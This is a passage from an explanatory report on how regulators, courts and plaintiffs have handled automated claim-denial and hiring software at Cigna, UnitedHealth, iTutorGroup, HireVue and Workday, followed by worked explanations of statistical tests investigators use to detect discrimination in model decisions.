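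Cigna wanted PxDx because it made rejecting claims almost free. Ordinarily, a nurse and then a doctor read a claim before rejecting it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for an inexpensive test was often cheaper than rejecting it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 rejections a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added the test. In another document, Cigna predicted that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx rejection.

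Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it. He said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for unneeded or harmful care, and that having a doctor review each one would add expense for no benefit. His argument has some force when a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, because reading the patient's file would then be a waste of time. It is weaker in van Terheyden's case, because the code that the software used from his claim did not show why his doctor had ordered the test.

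Cigna said that its PxDx system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It would not give further details. It also said that PxDx applies only after treatment, so it affects who pays but does not stop anyone from receiving care. However, patients who expect to pay hundreds of dollars themselves may skip their next test.

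### What officials asked Cigna

Officials responded quickly to the report. Maryland's insurance regulator said the system as described raised "some red flags". Washington's insurance commissioner said he and his counterparts in other states were searching their complaint files for signs of automatic rejection. Officials in California and Delaware said they would look more closely, and two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, according to a follow-up by ProPublica.

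Searching old complaints is sensible but may not turn up much. Van Terheyden knew nothing about PxDx when he received his bill, so a regulator would have to recognize the pattern from the wording of refusal letters like his.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, requested the number of claims each Cigna doctor had rejected through PxDx, how often patients appealed and won, and every memo on whether the process was legal. A former executive had told ProPublica that staff worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea.

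Rodgers also noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans under Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She suggested that PxDx might be making similar mistakes. The figures justify investigating, but they can't establish an error rate. Suppose an insurer rejects 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. The other 950 may have had weaker cases, or they may have paid the bill instead of appealing. To estimate the error rate, an investigator would need independent doctors to review a random sample of all the rejections.

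None of these officials appears to have announced a finding against Cigna.

### What the courts have ordered

Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. Cigna replied that their case rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the case proceed. The policyholders can pursue claims that Cigna failed in its duty to act in plan members' interests and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that Drozd relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

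The plaintiffs had more trouble with the simpler argument that Cigna owed them money. According to Thomson Reuters, the judge found that they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. As in the therapy case, challenging the procedure was easier than showing that a particular refusal was wrong.

Policyholders may also struggle to prove that software was involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* explains that some insurers have denied in court that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that outsiders have little evidence to show otherwise. A regulator could settle the question by asking for the claim's processing record.

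The case has moved slowly. Six people were suing Cigna in May 2025 (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). By August 2026 only two remained, and they and Cigna were asking for more time to question witnesses (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). In September 2025 the court approved a protective order (*Order*, 2025), which normally limits who may see a company's confidential documents. Even if the plaintiffs obtain the full history of PxDx, the public may learn little of it unless the case goes to trial.

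Ross and Herman's 2023 reports about elderly patients whose rehabilitation ended too soon concerned nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action in Minnesota, the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealthcare of using this AI model to withhold such care from people in Medicare Advantage plans. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in handling claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

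Mealey's' *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reported that the judge refused some of the plaintiffs' requests and gave UnitedHealthcare 21 days to produce the rest. The plaintiffs allege that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate". That rate would be extraordinary across all of the model's predictions, but it may cover only refusals that patients appealed, in which case it has the same weakness as the figures in the House committee's letter. The documents should help the plaintiffs find out which predictions the rate covers and whether employees felt free to depart from the model's estimate.

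### What New York now expects insurers to check

New York's financial regulator has since issued a circular letter explaining what it expects of insurers that use AI. If an insurer's assessment shows that a system disproportionately affects a demographic group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday. The letter is relevant to about 1,960 companies, including life, property and casualty insurers and some health insurers.

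This standard is stricter than the one the regulator appears to have applied to Goldman in the Apple Card case. But it would do little about systems like ALERT or PxDx unless they affected one demographic group more than another, because an insurer could pass by rejecting everyone's claims equally fast.

Even Impact Pro might have passed a simple version of the test. Black patients made up 11.9% of the people in Obermeyer and colleagues' data and 17.7% of those the software automatically selected, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An examiner who compared only those rates would have concluded that the software favored Black patients. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. That comparison required medical records that an insurer may not hold and an examiner may not think to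 request.

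## What happened to complaints about hiring software?

Researchers needed patients' medical records to find the bias in Impact Pro, but a woman who applied to iTutorGroup found bias in its hiring software by changing only her date of birth. The company hired people in the United States to tutor students in China. Its software immediately rejected her when she applied with her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same details with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reported.

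### An age limit in the software

The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination*. The commission said the software had rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023). Split equally among 200 people, that would be about $1,800 each.

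The case was easy to prove because the alleged rule was simple. The woman's two applications differed only in the date of birth, so nothing else in them could explain the different answers. A fixed cut-off gives the same answer every time, which means a single pair of applications can expose it. Applicants had typed in their dates of birth, so the EEOC did not have to estimate anyone's age. Because rejecting people for being 55 is disparate treatment, the EEOC also did not have to argue about whether a fairer rule would have served the business as well. The commission's later retreat from disparate impact would not prevent it from bringing the same case today.

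The same test, resubmitting an application with a different date of birth, would reveal much less about software that ranks applicants. A person's rank depends on who else has applied, which may change within a day. Most résumés also reveal age through graduation dates and career length, so changing only the date of birth does little to hide it. If the applicant shortens their career as well, the two applications also differ in experience.

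The alleged rule needed only one line of code and no AI, although Bloomberg Government called this the commission's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that the commission could have proved a case involving a model that learned its criteria from past hiring.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

HireVue's software was closer to that kind of model. The company sold assessments based on video interviews and games, and LexBlog reported that it had more than 700 corporate customers. On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FTC to investigate. EPIC (2019) accused HireVue of judging candidates' appearance with a secret algorithm and of falsely denying that it used facial recognition.

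HireVue said it could measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", a claim EPIC considered unproven. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC also alleged that some of the algorithms were secret even from HireVue. EPIC wanted the FTC to restrict the technology and make the company disclose how it worked. If HireVue did not understand some of its own algorithms, it might have been unable to explain why a candidate had failed, even after handing over the code.

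On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using "facial analysis" to assess candidates. EPIC (2021), which reported that the company acknowledged the public outcry, described the change as the end of HireVue's "facial recognition". Facial recognition usually means identifying a person, while facial analysis means inferring something about them from their face, so a company can truthfully deny doing the first while doing the second. It was for the FTC to decide whether HireVue's denial that it used facial recognition misled candidates, and the agency does not appear to have published a finding.

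The complaint probably contributed to HireVue's decision, but it is hard to say how much, because the company acted 14 months later and under wider criticism. Dropping facial analysis also did not resolve EPIC's objection to secret algorithms. Candidates whose faces the software had already scored did not learn whether those scores had kept them from getting a job.

The American Civil Liberties Union also sent the FTC a request about Aon's hiring tests in 2024, but it is now unlikely to lead to a discrimination case. In August 2026 the agency gave up all discrimination claims under Section 5, the law EPIC had relied on. It should still be able to act against a vendor that lies about what its test measures.

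Hoodline's *Feds Turn Up Heat on Big Banks over Secretive AI Hiring Filters* (March 2026) identifies no open federal inquiry, despite its headline. The only current investigation it names is by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, a plaintiffs' law firm that is examining how Wells Fargo hires. It also mentions a 2020 agreement between the Labor Department and Wells Fargo that included $7.8 million in back pay, but does not say that software had rejected the applicants involved. The article is labelled as AI-assisted and credits the story to another website, Technology.org.

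American Banker's *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use* describes one of the cases private lawyers have brought over such software. The headline is poor evidence of a federal inquiry, because an inquiry based only on unequal results would have contradicted the EEOC's instructions to its staff.

### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City tried to make employers publish some of the information that applicants lack. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains what it requires. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. The employer must post a summary of the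 results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and that they can ask for an alternative. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. None of these duties requires an employer to stop using a tool with poor results.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. It would not apply to a recruiter who gave a candidate's software score and interview equal weight, even if the recruiter followed the score almost every time. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, said many employers avoid the law by claiming that a person is involved (Columbia News Service, *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

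Few employers have published audits. Cornell University researchers found them at only 18 of 391 companies, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). A public tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, but two had taken their reports down. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also not use an automated hiring tool or may have decided that its tool is exempt. *Null Compliance* (2024) concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

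The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, it told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints. By June 2025 it had received two complaints, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. In testimony on a city bill, DCWP described its approach as "education-first" and said the subject had been outside its usual work.

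In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of those two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had made 12 test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's helpline, and only three reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

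But misrouted calls cannot fully explain such a low number. If only a quarter of complaints reached the department, the two it received would mean people made about eight in two years. That estimate is rough because it is based on only twelve calls, and people could also complain online, but even 50 complaints would be very few for a city the size of New York.

The comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same companies' published audits. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted their results. The department has a workbook for such reviews and can consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it didn't use the workbook or consult the office.

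Nobody has fully investigated those 17 possible violations. They concern the audits that employers must publish, so they do not show that any of the tools discriminated. The 32 companies are also likely to be among the more law-abiding, because the department took their names from research that listed employers with published audits. Its review left out employers that had published nothing, where an investigator would expect the worst violations. The comptroller's staff also searched EEOC cases and FTC complaints for other companies that the law might cover.

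The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It may be right about its resources, but its view of compliance carries little weight because it had checked 32 companies and missed most of what the auditors found. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified.

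The department has since gained money and staff. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, and algorithmic decisions were a focus of his first ten months, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The department also has a new research and analytics division, and Levine can issue subpoenas, so it could ask employers that have published no audit what software they use. A separate law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

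### The lawsuit against Workday

The largest American case over hiring software is a private lawsuit. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race to the software.

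"It didn't make sense that my failure rate was 100%," Mobley told The Wall Street Journal, as eFinancialCareers reported. The plaintiffs have since cited 2024 figures in which employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance of success, the odds of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700.

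But someone who applies mainly for jobs that are hard to get can expect far more rejections than average. With so many applicants, some will also be rejected 100 times through bad luck. Mobley's record was a good reason to examine the software, but it could not show that the software caused his rejections.

Workday says its software compares the words in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and rates the applicant as a strong, good, fair or low match. Employers can also add "knockout questions" that reject people automatically. The company says its customers make the hiring decisions. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing employees, so the software may favor applicants who resemble those employees. Workday denies this.

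In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs to argue disparate impact but rejected their claims that Workday had intended to discriminate. The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency relied on guidance it later deleted.

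On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). Workday argued that its tools worked differently for different employers. Lin held that Mobley had described a single policy of using Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

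Workday also objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Her order did not mean the claim was strong. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that plaintiffs have little to prove at this stage, and that courts examine the evidence much more closely if the defendant later asks them to break up the group.

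Applicants know which employer turned them down but seldom which software it used, which made it hard to tell whether they could join the case. The court's next order addressed this. In July 2025 it extended the case to a set of AI features called HiredScore and gave Workday until August 20 to identify the customers that used them, according to AI Standard of Care. Foley's *AI Hiring Targeted by Class Action and Proposed Legislation* explains that the list would help determine who could join. More than 15,000 applicants signed up by the deadline, which was March 7, 2026 according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs.

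In another ruling on June 22, 2026, Lin considered Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not protect people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs in other states. She disagreed because Workday had allegedly run the screening from its California headquarters. Duane Morris lawyers point out in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the ruling treats Workday as possibly liable for its own conduct as an employer's agent. If that view prevails, a vendor could not escape the law by saying it only supplies software.

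The plaintiffs may also pursue a claim that the software detects disability through proxies such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) described the ruling as a refusal to dismiss the claim. But according to Duane Morris, Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs could not add the claim so late, so the judge did not decide whether the theory was sound. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

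In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. In the filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

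If that is accurate, the age claim has a serious gap. iTutorGroup had every applicant's date of birth, but the applicants suing Workday may have to infer age from other details, such as graduation dates.

Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says they reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so they will mostly report rejections whatever the software did. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and check whether older people did worse at employers that used the features.

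Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. The case will be four years old by then, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The EEOC settled with iTutorGroup 15 months after suing, but the agency had a far simpler rule to prove in that case.

### Why so few applicants complain

Claims Journal reported that surveys suggest more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few people have sued over them. Experts attribute this to many applicants not knowing that an employer used such software, and to the complexity of lawsuits about new technology. Employers and vendors tend to believe that most of the tools are lawful. Workday says that its technology uses only qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, has suggested that the allegations against Workday may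 not reflect how most employers use AI.

The small number of complaints is consistent with both views. Applicants rejected by a biased tool get the same email as those rejected by a fair one, or hear nothing. Schellmann described job-seekers as "none the wiser".

The response to the Workday notice is the best evidence that complaints are rare partly because applicants don't know when software is used. The city received two complaints in two years, while more than 15,000 people joined the lawsuit after a court allowed lawyers to contact them. The comparison is imperfect because the notice went to applicants across the country, and joining a lawsuit might bring them money. Still, it shows that many rejected applicants will come forward once someone tells them that software may have been involved, though not that the software treated them unfairly.

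University of Washington researchers gave language models matched résumés, and the models favored those with names that people perceive as white about 85% of the time, according to Hoodline. The result shows that such models can discriminate, but the study didn't measure how often the products that employers buy do so.

Both explanations could be partly right. Most tools may be lawful, and people harmed by the unlawful ones may not know it. The legal standard is also changing. If courts adopt the Justice Department's June 2026 reading of disparate impact, more tools will be lawful without having improved.

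New York's law requires employers to tell applicants about the software. If an employer illegally fails to do so, its applicants don't know they have anything to complain about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will tend to miss the employers that disclose least. The city could find out how common such violations are by asking a random sample of employers with no published audit what software they use, but it told the comptroller that it would not set up a process to look for them this way.

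## How can investigators test a model for discrimination?

An investigator can test a model's results without reading its code. The tests require a table with a row for every applicant, showing the decision and the applicant's group, such as sex or race. Some tests also require the model's inputs, or a record of what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid. The applicants suing Workday may not have the age data they need to run these tests for their age discrimination claim.

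### Comparing selection rates

The simplest test compares how often each group succeeds. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender, which approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women. The women's approval rate (45%) divided by the men's (60%) is 0.75.

The ratio measures the size of the gap but takes no account of luck. For that, investigators can calculate a z-score, which is the gap divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. This lender approved 52.5% of all its applicants. If sex made no difference, the typical chance variation (the standard deviation) in the gap would be:

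√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0223, or 2.23 percentage points

The 15-point gap is about 6.7 times its standard error, so the z-score is 6.7. Analysts commonly call a score beyond about 2 statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a score that extreme less than 5% of the time. Chance would produce a score as extreme as 6.7 about once in 50 billion tries.

The z-score depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 20 men and 20 women, the same approval rates would give a score just under 1, which is weak evidence of a real difference. With 100,000 of each, approval rates of 60% and 59.5% would give a score of 2.3. A very large lender can therefore have a statistically significant gap that affects a very small share of applicants, while a serious gap at a small lender may look like chance.

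### What the four-fifths rule proves

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). The invented lender's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold, although the agencies wrote the rule for employers. Upstart's monitor chose a stricter threshold of 0.90.

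The 0.8 threshold does not by itself determine whether an employer discriminated illegally. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can count as evidence of discrimination if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men.

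Courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. The Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, seven years before the rule existed, so Chien and colleagues are wrong to write that the court endorsed it in that case. In 1988 the court described it as no more than a rule of thumb. Even a convincing gap between groups only obliges an employer to justify its practice. Software developers often overlook this. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found that developers had turned one small part of the law into a general measure of fairness and built it into popular testing software.

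The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. If one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, its ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If another hires 90% and 73%, its ratio is 0.81, which is above the threshold. But for every 100 applicants from each group, the second employer rejects 17 more Black applicants than white applicants, while the first rejects one more for every 200.

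Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no, so they can pass the test without treating people equally. A vendor can choose a passing score that men and women reach at similar rates, even though the model ranks most of the men higher. If the employer then interviews from the top of the list down, the women who passed may never get an interview. An investigator should therefore ask for the scores as well as the pass rates, and find out how employees used them.

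The guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that called them unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to withdraw them but has said that this would not affect how other agencies apply them, National Law Review reported. Courts already rely mainly on other statistical tests, so private plaintiffs would lose little if the rule disappeared.

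### Comparing similar applicants

A gap in approval rates may reflect lawful differences between the groups. Investigators usually check this with a regression that compares people who are alike in other respects. For loan approvals, a common form is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × long history

Here p is the chance of approval, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. "Woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. "Long history" is 1 for someone with a long credit history and 0 for anyone else. Statistical software finds the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best fit the lender's decisions. A negative b₁ means that women have lower odds of approval than men with similar credit histories. A real analysis would add a term for each additional control, such as income or debt.

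Suppose the invented lender's 2,000 applicants divide as follows:

| Credit history | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Short | 120 of 400 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Without the credit-history term, b₁ is about −0.61, which means women's odds of approval are about 55% of men's. Adding the term brings b₁ to zero, because the lender approves men and women with similar histories equally often. The whole gap arises because fewer women have long histories.

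That alone would not clear the lender. As in the Apple Card case, the regression could not show whether credit history fairly measured how reliably women repay.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses the *Griggs* case to illustrate the problem. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same schooling and could have missed the harm. Similarly, controlling for neighborhood would hide redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods.

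Leaving out a control can cause the opposite mistake. If a lender properly considers payment history, and payment history differs between groups, a regression without it can falsely indicate discrimination. An investigator therefore has to justify each control.

Jung and colleagues propose using the controls only to estimate risk. The analyst first predicts each person's risk from all the available information, including race, then compares decisions about people with similar predicted risk. Finally, the analyst tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gap was substantially larger than the one estimated by an ordinary regression with every available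 control. The method is harder to use in lending because nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

### Adding repayment records

Repayment records can show whether a lender demanded more of one group. If the women it approved repay more often than the men, it may have approved only women who were exceptionally likely to repay. But this comparison can also mislead. In another example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance holds both groups to the same standard, but its Black borrowers will repay more often.

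*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proved that combining the two comparisons, of approval rates and repayment rates, can solve this problem. If a lender approves one group less often than another, and that group's borrowers also repay more often, the lender must have held the group to a higher standard. This assumes, roughly, that risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups. The approval rates need no controls, so the investigator avoids the argument over which ones to include.

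The researchers found that the assumption was approximately true in data from four settings, including an online lender. It can fail if the lender can tell safe borrowers from risky ones more easily in one group than in the other. In their invented example, a lender applies the same standard to everyone but approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and the first group repays more often (67% against 62%). An investigator who relied on the combined test would wrongly accuse that lender.

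### Estimating race from surname and address

All these tests require the investigator to know each applicant's group. When a firm has no record of race, US investigators often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r:

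P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of that race, and P(g | r) is the share of all members of that race who live in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for Black residents and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for white residents. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is therefore 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.004), or about 82%.

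*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403, who has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. The formula assumes that surname is unrelated to address among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

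Wrong labels mix the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the groups are equal in size, and 80% of each group is labelled correctly. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. The rate for those labelled B is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of the true 10.

That calculation assumes mistakes are random, but real ones follow a pattern. A method that relies on addresses is most likely to identify Black applicants correctly when they live in mostly Black neighborhoods. If those neighborhoods are poorer, the people it labels Black will have lower approval rates than Black applicants in general, and the estimated approval gap will be too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) reports a test on public mortgage data, which record race. The researchers estimated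 race from location alone. They overstated the gap when they gave each applicant a fixed label, but understated it when they counted each applicant partly in every group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities.

*STRATA* (2025) cites a finding that these errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. Critics therefore had grounds to question the CFPB's use of such estimates in car-loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. But Xin and colleagues found that the errors can shrink a measured gap as well as enlarge it, even when most of the labels are right, so they do not always work against the lender.

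*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for correcting the bias that arises when investigators have to estimate applicants' race. It works if surname has no effect on the decision once race, address and other recorded characteristics are taken into account. This assumption would be false if, for example, employees judged applicants by how foreign their names sounded. An investigator could also ask a random sample of applicants to state their race, and use the answers to measure how much the estimates distort the gap between groups.

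### Sending matched applications

Investigators can test a model without estimating anyone's race by sending matched applications, two applications that are identical except for one detail. The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup did this, changing only her date of birth. An investigator with access to a working copy of the model can repeat the test thousands of times by changing one input in real applications and running them again.

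In a paired test, investigators focus on the pairs in which only one application succeeds. Suppose an investigator sends an employer 500 pairs of résumés, with a typically white name on one résumé in each pair and a typically Black name on the other. In 60 pairs, only the résumé with the white name gets an interview, and in 30, only the one with the Black name does. If names made no difference, those 90 pairs should split about evenly. The z-score is (60 − 30) ÷ √90, or about 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

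If matched applications, which differ in only one detail, get different results, that is strong evidence that the detail affected the result. Identical results are much weaker evidence that the model is fair. For example, if a lender's model never receives applicants' sex, changing the sex on an application won't change the result, even if the model penalizes short credit histories and women are more likely to have them. Matched applications are therefore better at detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact.

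### Searching for a fairer model

An investigator who has found a gap next asks whether the firm could have avoided it. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 400 of each would repay. Two hypothetical models each refuse all 200 applicants who would default, but also refuse 100 who would have repaid.

| | Model A | Model B |
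|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 30 men, 70 women | 50 men, 50 women |
| Approval rate for men | 74% | 70% |
| Approval rate for women | 66% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |

If the lender uses Model A, Model B is a less discriminatory alternative. To look for one, an analyst can train many models with different inputs and settings, discard any that are less accurate than the current model, and compare the gaps in the rest. The analyst should then test the best candidate on new applicants, because the best result among hundreds of models may be partly due to chance.

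*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a firm that makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. Chien and colleagues say that investigators lack efficient ways to search for such models. Both can be right, because a firm has training data and engineers that an outsider lacks. The parties can also disagree about what counts as equally accurate, as Upstart and its monitor did.

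Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer checking whether a test with an adverse impact predicts job performance should also look for alternatives. In court, though, the person complaining must find one, and Raghavan and Kim note that very few complainants have won this way.

The Justice Department's 2026 opinion creates a risk for firms that search for fairer models. It treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Choosing between models before anyone has applied is different from taking away results that people have earned. But a cautious employer may still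 hesitate to consider racial effects when choosing a model, even though the opinion accepts that refusing a fairer alternative can be illegal.

### A new measure for Facebook's advertisements

Approval rates were no help in the housing case against Meta because people don't apply to see advertisements. The federal housing department investigated before referring the case to the Justice Department, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The 2022 settlement required a new measure that compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did.

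Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. Each group's eligible share is its share of all the advertisements that audience saw in the past 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. The settlement calls the difference the variance:

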